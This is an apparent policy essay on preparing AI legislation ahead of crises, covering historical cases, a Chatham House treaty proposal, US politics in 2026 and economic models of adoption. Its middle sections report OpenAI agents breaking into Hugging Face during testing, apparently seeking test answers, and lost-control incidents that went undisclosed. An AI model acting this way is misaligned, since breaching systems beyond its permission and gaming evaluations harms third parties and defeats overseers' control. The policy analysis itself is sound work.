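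Waiting for the crisis also had a drawback. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, knew that Congress would act only if they could honestly say that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, so they told Congress that it was. Swagel thinks the warning and the sight of Congress floundering helped frighten families and firms into cutting spending. He can't say by how much, and he thinks the lockup would probably have happened anyway.

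### Four more cases

TARP was unusually fast, and the other cases that people cite for Friedman's argument vary a lot:

| Case | Ready beforehand | Who had prepared it | Time from shock to adoption | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, 2008 | A memo with four options | Treasury staff | 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy | $700 billion fund |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Surveillance powers that Congress had not granted | Mainly the Justice Department | 45 days | Wider surveillance powers, many with expiry dates |
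| Cyber incident reporting law, 2022 | More than 80 recommendations | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public | Duty on critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Non-binding guidelines | International Atomic Energy Agency | 5 months | Binding duty to notify other countries, and a framework for assistance |
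| CARES Act, 2020 | Existing loan, benefit and tax rebate programs | Earlier Congresses and federal agencies | 16 days after the WHO declared a pandemic | About $2.2 trillion in relief |

The Patriot Act is probably the closest fit to Friedman's description. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had stalled for lack of political will became the core of the law within weeks of the September 11 attacks. One was wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a person rather than a single phone line. The Justice Department had asked for this after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The Senate passed the act by 98 votes to 1 in October 2001. Congress set many of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005, which gave it a chance to reconsider them in calmer conditions, but it made most of them permanent in 2006. If the law is proof that preparation works, it is also proof that preparation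 can help pass powers that civil liberties groups have opposed for years, at a time when few legislators are willing to argue.

The cyber case is weaker evidence for Friedman's claim than it looks. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy for cyber defense, and the commission reported in March 2020. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had got into US government networks through widely used software. But Congress didn't pass the reporting law for another 15 months. By then a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast, and Russia had invaded Ukraine. It's hard to say which of these shocks led Congress to act, or whether any single one did. The duty to report also couldn't take effect until the responsible agency issued a detailed rule,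 which it only proposed in April 2024.

The commission also did well without a crisis. Congress put about two dozen of its recommendations into the annual defense bill, which both chambers had passed by December 11, 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. According to gabsherm, the government implemented roughly 80% of the full list over five years. Few sets of proposals do that well, but the commission had a mandate from Congress, and four of its members were sitting legislators who could put its ideas into bills themselves. An advocacy group with equally good ideas would have neither advantage, and it may have a better chance if it tries to get a proposal into a bill that has to pass every year than if it waits for a disaster.

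After the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. By September 26, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. They could act this quickly because the agency had issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The guidelines were non-binding, but the disaster made governments willing to put much the same content into treaties.

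The agency had no comparable text ready on reactor safety, which was the harder subject. Countries agreed within five months that they must tell their neighbors about an accident, but took eight years to agree on how to prevent one. The resulting Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, is mild, relying on countries to review each other's reports rather than on inspections or penalties.

During the pandemic, Congress mostly enlarged programs that already existed. The CARES Act added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, ran its emergency loans to small firms through an existing loan program, and sent most adults up to $1,200. Those checks were partly modeled on the February 2008 stimulus. According to Swagel, most of the 2008 money went out between late April and mid-July. In 2020 the first payments arrived about two weeks after the president signed the law. Working payment systems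 mattered more here than any draft bill, and the money came late where those systems were poor, as in many state unemployment offices.

A crisis can help a prepared policy become law without making it last. In a later relief law, passed in March 2021, Congress adopted a larger child tax credit that its supporters had written into bills years earlier. The sponsors could secure the increase for only one year, and they failed to find the votes to extend it once the emergency had faded.

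### The Chatham House proposal

The fullest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. It starts from the view that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible at present. The United States has little reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China won't accept outside inspection of its companies' models. Agreement may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for that moment a second-best approach and don't claim that a crisis is desirable.

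They compare three past crises, which they chose partly because governments responded to them in different ways:

- In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries intervened heavily. Lasting institutions followed, including the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and stricter capital rules for banks.
- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre handled the response largely through informal contacts, and the UK then centralized how it deals with such attacks.
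- In the COVID-19 pandemic, countries mostly improvised on their own. More than 7 million people died by the official count, and the international agreement that followed left the sharing of vaccines and the financing of preparedness without binding commitments.

From these they draw four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The first is framing, or whether people see the incident as a shared threat or as somebody else's failure. The second is legitimate authority, because officials can act fast only if others accept their right to decide. The third is existing pathways, such as legal mandates and international forums, since crises speed up their use but rarely create them. The fourth is incentives, which must stay aligned long enough that governments don't drop the reforms once the emergency is over.

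This is a sensible checklist, but three cases can't show that these four factors are the ones that matter. The judgments were also made after the fact. The World Health Organization had emergency procedures and a worldwide membership before COVID-19, so it could have counted as an existing pathway. Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a missing foundation because it lacked enforcement powers. That is fair, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also had little power to compel anyone in 1986. They count WannaCry as a domestic success but note that it led to minimal international governance, so two of the three cases are disappointing for a paper about global coordination.

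The most specific recommendation is to write "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Governments would agree on the scope, main obligations and wording in advance. They would write the text in modules so that negotiators could pick the parts that suit the crisis, and would plan to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones. Harder questions, such as who bears the costs and how far a treaty may limit sovereignty, could wait until states decide whether to bring it into force.

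The precedent they offer is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The United States had led the drafting years before the politics came right, and the finished draft made agreement quicker. The example does show that a draft can usefully sit in a drawer. But no sudden disaster produced the amendment. Negotiators spent years wearing down objections, inside a treaty system that already worked well, over chemicals for which industry had substitutes. (The paper describes the result as protection for the ozone layer, but these gases are mainly a climate problem.)

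A draft agreement that puts off the hard questions also saves less time than it appears to. The dispute between the United States and China over AI is largely about verification, so a draft that leaves verification for later skips the part most likely to hold up negotiations in an emergency. Judging by the Chernobyl conventions, such a draft could realistically establish a duty to report serious incidents and to help other countries deal with them. That would be worth having, and governments could write it now. Limits on what companies may build would probably take much longer, with or without a crisis.

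### Cases picked by outcome

People who argue for preparing proposals before a crisis find their examples by starting with a law that passed and tracing its origins. Nearly every law follows some earlier proposal, so this method will almost always make preparation seem important. A fair test would start with prepared proposals, or with shocks, and count how many led to legislation.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven landmark US laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act, and its findings fit poorly with both of Friedman's claims. It finds no consistent pattern of responding to crises. It describes unpredictable events and promoters whose proposals changed substantially on their way through Congress, as the Treasury's three pages did. Because it studies only proposals that became law, it offers no evidence about those that failed.

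Research that starts with crises and traces their political effects is less encouraging than the anecdotes. In a 1998 article on focusing events, Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The effects differed by field, depending partly on whether experts and advocates were already organized to make use of the event. This supports preparation, but mostly by developing people and organizations rather than drafting documents.

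Two later studies come closer to measuring how often crises change policy. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues, in *Nature Communications* in 2021, followed 85 countries over eight years and found that those that suffered more frequent or more severe natural disasters generally did not go on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, examined about 25 years of gun legislation in US states. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced over the following year by about 15%. In states with Republican legislatures, it also increased by about 75% the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions. Under Democratic legislatures, it had no significant effect on the laws enacted.

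The gun study is the better guide to a contested subject like AI, although American gun politics is an extreme case. The shock reliably put the issue on the agenda, but the people already in power decided what passed, and they often passed the opposite of what most advocates of "using the crisis" wanted. Republican legislators also had proposals ready, such as letting more people carry guns for self-defense. Advocates who prepare a proposal and wait for a disaster therefore also depend on who holds office when it happens.

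A prepared proposal can go unused even in the crisis it was written for. In October 2007, Treasury economists designed a subsidy to pay lenders to cut interest rates for struggling homeowners, and calculated that it could prevent several million foreclosures. Neither the White House nor Congress wanted to spend public money on borrowers they saw as irresponsible, so the idea sat unused through the worst of 2008. The Obama administration adopted it in 2009, after an election had changed who was making the decision. The earlier work was still useful then, though the delay came too late for any homes the subsidy would have saved in the meantime.

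Friedman's advice also applies to bad proposals, because people with a proposal ready and a way to get it heard have an advantage in a crisis whatever the proposal's quality. Economic Sociology cites Naomi Klein's work for the argument that his followers used crises to push through free-market policies. People who fear that somebody else will exploit the next crisis therefore have a reason to prepare even if they dislike the approach, because lawmakers may otherwise adopt their opponents' draft.

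AI companies are probably better prepared than their critics to shape policy in a crisis. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States, backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. Meanwhile, several government bodies that might have given independent advice have closed or become inactive. Safety researchers have published many proposals, but in an emergency, officials will mostly turn to people they already know. If only the companies have built those relationships, they may well write the first draft of an AI crisis law.

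## When an AI shock opens no window, or the wrong one

A prepared proposal is no use if the expected crisis never comes, or if it comes and people don't see it as a problem with AI. Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that many people in AI policy are counting on a shock without asking what it would look like. He compares them to French military planners in the 1930s, who were alarmed by Germany's behavior and finished the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications suited to the previous war. The German army went around it in 1940.

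### Leicht's case against wake-up calls

Leicht first doubts that useful warnings will come. If safeguards on AI models stop most casual misuse, there may be no AI equivalent of the petty criminal. Only determined groups that hunt for loopholes or run a stolen model would get past the safeguards, and they might do enormous damage. The public would then see either nothing or a catastrophe, and governments would have no medium-sized incidents to learn from.

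Near-misses don't fill this gap, because few people hear about them. An AI agent might order a dangerous pathogen and fail only because the seller became suspicious. Leicht thinks a case like this would make a worrying slide in a presentation but wouldn't change the politics. If AI disasters are becoming more likely rather than gradually larger, there may be no visible event before the disaster.

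Job losses might never make headlines either. Consulting and software firms would hire fewer people each year and online gigs would become a little scarcer, but no town would empty out. By the time enough people had lost work to frighten politicians, it would be too late for policies meant to prevent the losses, though not for income support.

People may also discover AI's part in a disaster too late. A cyberattack planned with AI would look much like one by unusually skilled criminals. People would deal with the power cuts and ransom demands first, and ask how the attackers became so capable much later. By then, legislators might have tightened security rules for hospitals and electricity companies but done nothing about the AI models. Leicht therefore wants policy organizations to invest in identifying quickly when AI has contributed to a harm, which would be worth doing even if his other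 arguments are wrong.

He also worries that a shock may empower the wrong people, at least in the eyes of today's AI policy specialists. If a fake video of a senior official caused a stock market panic, legislators would probably regulate social media platforms. After mass layoffs they would call in unions and employers, some of whom blame the AI policy world for the trouble. People in AI safety discuss a similar scenario, in which someone releases a model that anyone can download and that hacks as well as the best closed models. A wave of ransomware follows, and the public demands a ban on open models. A ban might reduce the hacking, but it would not make a company less likely to lose control of its own system.

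Finally, Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because it forces politicians to form opinions on AI, and those opinions will have hardened by the time a more relevant disaster occurs. He recommends building alliances now with groups that a shock might suddenly make important, such as unions and AI ethicists. The advice is sensible, but he offers little evidence that the first shock matters so much.

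### The electoral calendar

Even a shock that everyone blames on AI might come at a bad point in the electoral cycle. Early in 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted deadlock until the November midterms because Congressional Democrats had no reason to hurry. They could probably get any law available in 2026 on better terms in 2027, and meanwhile they could campaign against Republicans on AI.

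He expected a brief policy window to open soon after the new Congress convened in January 2027, when far fewer members would be content with having done nothing. It would close around late 2027, as the presidential primaries approached, because politicians who want to campaign on an issue have little interest in settling it first.

Leicht expects any law from this window to be a bundle of compromises, and he expects negotiators to readily drop a separate chapter on frontier AI if it held up a deal. He advises advocates to work their ideas into bills on subjects that voters already care about. In a child safety bill, for example, they could argue for testing whether models flatter and deceive users, rather than for age checks. Advocates would therefore need to prepare separate provisions that could fit into several different laws, much like Chatham House's treaty modules, rather than one complete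 bill.

The calendar is also easier to plan around than shocks are, because everyone knows when the next election is.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them largely by itself. The White House had already published a national framework for AI legislation in March. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described renewed momentum for a federal law but no roadmap for passing one, and Republicans in Congress disagreed about what it should contain. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, said he was very optimistic about getting something done, but Mueller (2026) noted in *White House doubles down on AI bill* that Democrats opposed the framework. So when Mythos appeared, the proposal had the president's backing but no majority.

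President Trump's first major response was an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity, signed on June 2, about two months after the release. An order needs no votes, so it avoided the problem that had held up the framework. But it surprised the senators who were negotiating a bill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that the order further complicated the negotiations and quoted Senator Mike Rounds asking for a few days "to put everything together again."

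The White House could announce a policy quickly, but drafting the details took months. The order called for a regulatory framework, which the administration had still not released on October 6, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). By then, two Democratic senators were asking how much influence the industry had over the framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September deadlock

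The July incident was a much clearer focusing event. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California later said in a complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a test.

By September, AI was a leading subject in Washington, partly because Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives had asked for development to slow down. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Trump had been calling the alarm a "hoax" on social media, and on September 14 he posted that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over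 the companies. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the election "essentially shut". On September 29, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled, although a bill had still been expected 19 days earlier.

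Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House that same day. He signed an accord with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and senior figures from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that some companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no means of enforcement.

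The accord mattered more than this suggests. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Setting a deadline is an improvement on many voluntary programs, although it's unclear what would happen to a company that missed it.

While Trump was meeting the executives, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident threatened national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress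 continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Warner's colleague Brian Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to deal with a catastrophic AI event if one happened before the election. Otherwise, he thought Congress should take up the issue in the session after the election. Even a sponsor of the bill was not treating the July break-in as a big enough shock to force a vote.

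### Old laws did more than new ones

While Congress argued, enforcement agencies used powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Trump had not seemed to be counting on the FTC. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could handle AI misuse, but left out the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

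California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, sent a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. He based the suit on general law rather than on SB 53, accusing OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. One of his main allegations is that the company misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

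The law allows civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total for both defendants would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. More seriously, the state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

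Private lawyers acted faster than the state, and by the end of September they had filed a class action over the break-in under a California computer crime law. According to Duball, they also cite SB 53 to claim that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by arguing that its agents acted autonomously. If a court agrees, SB 53 will have had a use other than transparency.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Time since the shock | What it used |
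|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | June 2 | About 2 months after Mythos | Presidential powers |
| FTC inquiry | Began in the summer, confirmed in mid-October | Start date unclear | Existing consumer protection powers |
| White House accord | September 29 | 10 weeks after OpenAI's announcement | Voluntary promises, some of them old |
| Warner's bill | September 29, blocked | 10 weeks | A new, pared-down text |
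| California's lawsuit | November 16 | 17 weeks | Existing state law |
| Three stronger bills in Congress | By December 4, none passed | About 19 weeks | One revised bill and two new texts |

Trump was partly right, then, that governments already had power over these companies. But a lawsuit deals with past conduct by one company, and the court can order changes only if the state wins. It can't require OpenAI's competitors to test their models before release, which several of the neglected bills in Congress would have done.

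### The bills that Congress passed over

Congress had plenty of proposals to choose from in September:

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a House bill that would make large developers publish their safety frameworks. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bipartisan bill for an Energy Department program to test advanced models, including for the risk of losing control of them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.
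- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, wanted to require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. He had not released the text.

The Hawley-Blumenthal and Lieu-Moran bills dealt directly with the kind of failure that had just happened. The sponsors had drafted them and found partners in the other party, but they didn't have the support of the president or the leaders who decide what reaches the floor. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and policy streams were ready but the politics stream wasn't.

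Some of the preparation also caused problems. The Obernolte-Trahan bill's limit on state laws put off some safety advocates and Democrats, while Cruz insisted that federal standards had to address state laws. Both sides had been arguing about this since well before July, and the shock didn't settle it.

Other preparatory work had aged. Johnson said that the ideas in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and the lack of consensus. Johnson opposed legislation, so this claim helped his case, and a recommendation to train more government specialists, for example, would still be relevant after two years. But proposals tied to what models can currently do probably need regular revision, or opponents will have an easy excuse to ignore them.

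### Congress and China at the end of 2026

Democrats won the midterms and will retake control of Congress in January. By December 4, three stronger bills had been proposed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in detail. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so all three leave out the provision that had divided people in September.

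Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Such a requirement was outside the Overton window not long ago, but Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing.

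The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. It is the only one of the bills with sponsors from both parties, although just one sponsor is a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

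Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will expire with the current Congress, so in practice these are proposals for the window that Leicht expects in 2027. The 18-month delay matters even more on his timetable, because if the president signed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, after the next presidential election. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override him. Leicht predicted that Trump would accept a law that Congress agreed on, because a veto would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028, but that prediction seems optimistic after September.

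Congress may also use the window for something else. In the first week of December, the hearings that angered members of both parties were about whether Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had been unaware of any diversion. Members were already planning more hearings and subpoenas, which will compete with the safety bills for time. The hearings might make stricter chip export controls more likely, but those controls wouldn't stop an American company's agents from escaping a test. This is fairly close to Leicht's warning that attention may come but benefit a different cause.

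The Chinese government, too, has done more about related problems than about loss of control. In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This is probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, as it was after Chernobyl. Days later, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the controls wouldn't require Chinese developers to test their models more carefully.

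### How Leicht's claims held up

Leicht's electoral forecast was the most accurate. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms, despite an incident he hadn't predicted. However, he had expected Democrats to be the main obstacle. That fits the spring, when they opposed the White House framework, but by September they were asking for votes and Republicans were refusing to hold them.

His claim about near-misses looks weaker. The Hugging Face break-in did some harm but mattered mostly as a warning of what might happen next time, and it still led to lawsuits, a White House summit and several bills. It also didn't take long to identify AI as the cause, because OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Investigators won't have that advantage when a criminal hides their use of a model. And if California's figures are right, the public hadn't heard about most of OpenAI's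 other incidents.

The idea that politicians get only one formative shock also seems too strong. Positions kept changing after September, at least among Democrats, and the December bills go further than the ones Congress had ignored. But no bill has passed, so it's too early to say whether the new positions will survive negotiation.

This evidence comes from one year in one country, with a president openly hostile to regulation and an election in November. It shows that a visible AI failure and several ready bills don't guarantee a federal law within five months. But five months is too short to conclude that the bills were wasted effort, since Congress took three times as long to pass the cyber reporting law. No one can separate the effect of the break-in from that of Amodei's call for a slowdown or the approaching election. The year also provided little evidence about Leicht's claims on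 job losses, or on disasters in which AI's role emerges late.

### A crisis plan for each organization

An organization that can't predict the next shock can still decide in advance what it would do in the first few days. A memo written for an event in early 2026 urged AI policy groups to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in the world. When its author asked people who expected such a moment soon what they would do, they usually said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The author thinks this is far too vague, because officials in a real emergency have no time to think and fall back on strategies they already know.

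The memo asks every AI organization to pick the one to three crises it considers most likely and write a checklist for each, with specific tasks that staff could start on immediately. Organizations would update the checklists twice a year and use them to work out what they would wish they had done before the crisis. Often that is getting to know officials' staff and the people who work for those staff. The memo acknowledges that most groups will probably guess the wrong crisis, but says an imperfect plan is still better than none. Paulson took a similar view of the Treasury's exercises before 2008.

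The author published the memo after the Hugging Face incident and reported that some people had found planning inspired by it very helpful in their response. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is secondhand, comes from the person who recommended the plans, and doesn't include what anyone did differently. A plan could easily help a small organization brief reporters and congressional staff within hours without changing any policy, and Congress passed nothing that autumn. Still, a checklist takes a few days of work, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

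Deciding when to use the plan is harder. The memo warns that a group that declares an emergency too early will damage everyone else's credibility, and that fear of this will probably make most groups act too late. Some of the memo's readers thought the moment had already come and wanted to push for policies at once, while others expected at least one bigger shock. An organization could avoid that argument during a crisis by writing down beforehand which events would trigger its plan.

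## Acting now, waiting, or paying to keep the choice open

A government can pay for a draft bill, a testing team and a crisis plan, and then no crisis comes. Or a crisis comes and the legislature passes nothing, as happened in Congress after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Whether the money was well spent depends on probabilities that nobody knows well, but we can work through the logic with a few numbers.

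### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information. In finance, a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment. A company that waits a year before building a factory may learn that nobody wants the product. If it builds now, it gives up the chance to learn this first, so it should expect more than a small profit before it commits to something it can't undo.

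In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies this to regulators. They can act now or hold their authority in reserve, so the full value of a new rule includes its effect on their later freedom to choose. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. The lawsuit and the federal inquiry that followed the Hugging Face break-in support this point.

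But acting and waiting can both be hard to undo. A bad rule may be permanent, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed mandates in a new field risk "freezing early assumptions into law". A harm may also be permanent, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Option value therefore favors whichever choice is easier to undo, which isn't necessarily waiting. A government that waits keeps its choice of rules open, but the technology spreads in the meantime.

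The option to regulate may also expire. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window", a period when large developers' models are far ahead of those anyone can train on a small, fixed budget. Rules can target just a few companies during that period, but afterwards a regulator would have to watch a huge number of users.

The same reasoning counts against promising not to regulate. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, is glad that a proposed moratorium on AI rules failed, because a government might need to act urgently at any point. He is also wary of regulating out of precaution or a wish to lead the world. A moratorium would remove the flexibility that Rinehart values, so anyone who opposes early rules for his reasons should be uneasy about a multi-year ban on them.

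*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can adopt AI now, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using the technology, while one that pays for a pilot gains knowledge and can still make the final decision later. Preparation is roughly the government's version of a pilot. The paper repeats a caution from earlier research that something is a real option only if its holder has a credible right to use it, limited losses, and a real decision to make later. A draft bill that no president would sign doesn't meet the first condition.

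### Economic models of how fast to go

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. The damage increases with the technology's capability.

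Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. A government that cared about everyone's welfare would let a sector switch only when

gain from switching today > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. If every sector could switch back, η and the whole right-hand side would be zero, so in this model the case for delay comes entirely from irreversibility.

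In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because it makes the eventual damage larger, and because getting enormous future gains a few years late loses relatively little. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

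Much of the slowness comes from how slowly society learns in the model. With these numbers, 20 quiet years lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values are hugely uncertain, so nobody should read the 40 years as a recommendation.

Some of the model's assumptions also fit AI badly. It has only one country, so it can't show what happens when a rival moves faster. It also counts a year without disaster as evidence that the technology is safe, however capable the technology later becomes. With AI, a safe year with today's systems is only weak evidence about far more capable ones.

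Economists have argued most about the assumption that society learns just by letting time pass. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumes that regulators find out about harms only by watching people use AI, and he gets nearly the opposite answer. Under that assumption, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption reveals the problems sooner. His case is stronger when adoption is reversible.

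Both assumptions are true of some risks. The effects of AI on schooling or hiring probably show up only once people use it. But specialists can test whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen before it is released, and finding out through wide release would be very dangerous.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, can't scale it back down, and may care less than society does about the harm. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Limiting scaling now keeps open the option of stopping it later and gives the government time to build institutions. It is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would want to keep at every later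 stage, so the government doesn't have to commit itself in advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, and those questions make up most of the practical problem. They also say the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated June 2, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, so they might word that assessment differently now.

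*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a proposal that is closer to actual legislation. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Taxing harm works less well in the paper's model because developers are more optimistic than society about the risks, and regulators can't observe what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company voluntarily limiting deployment in order to learn.

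Two features of this model limit its usefulness for the most dangerous systems. First, it represents irreversibility by giving the later period no weight. Testing before an irreversible release therefore has no value in the model, and the regulator should simply permit systems with positive expected benefits and forbid the others. That seems wrong, since a small test should be most useful just before an irreversible step. Second, the model assumes that harm grows with the number of users. The July break-in happened during a company's own evaluation, without any customers, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

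Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also make companies deploy AI too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long while a rival takes the risks of experimenting.

These models mostly compare speeds of adoption, and the regulators in them can act at once and want what is best for society. The models don't include the value of a draft bill or trained staff, which matter because real governments are slow and often fail to act.

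### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a serious AI disruption has probability p and would cause a loss of 100 in an unprepared country. Preparation costs 2 and cuts the loss to 40. A binding rule passed now loses 15 in benefits whether or not the disruption happens, and cuts the loss from disruption to 10.

| Choice | Cost in every case | Loss if disruption comes | Expected cost at p = 20% |
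|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Prepare | 2 | 40 | 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 |
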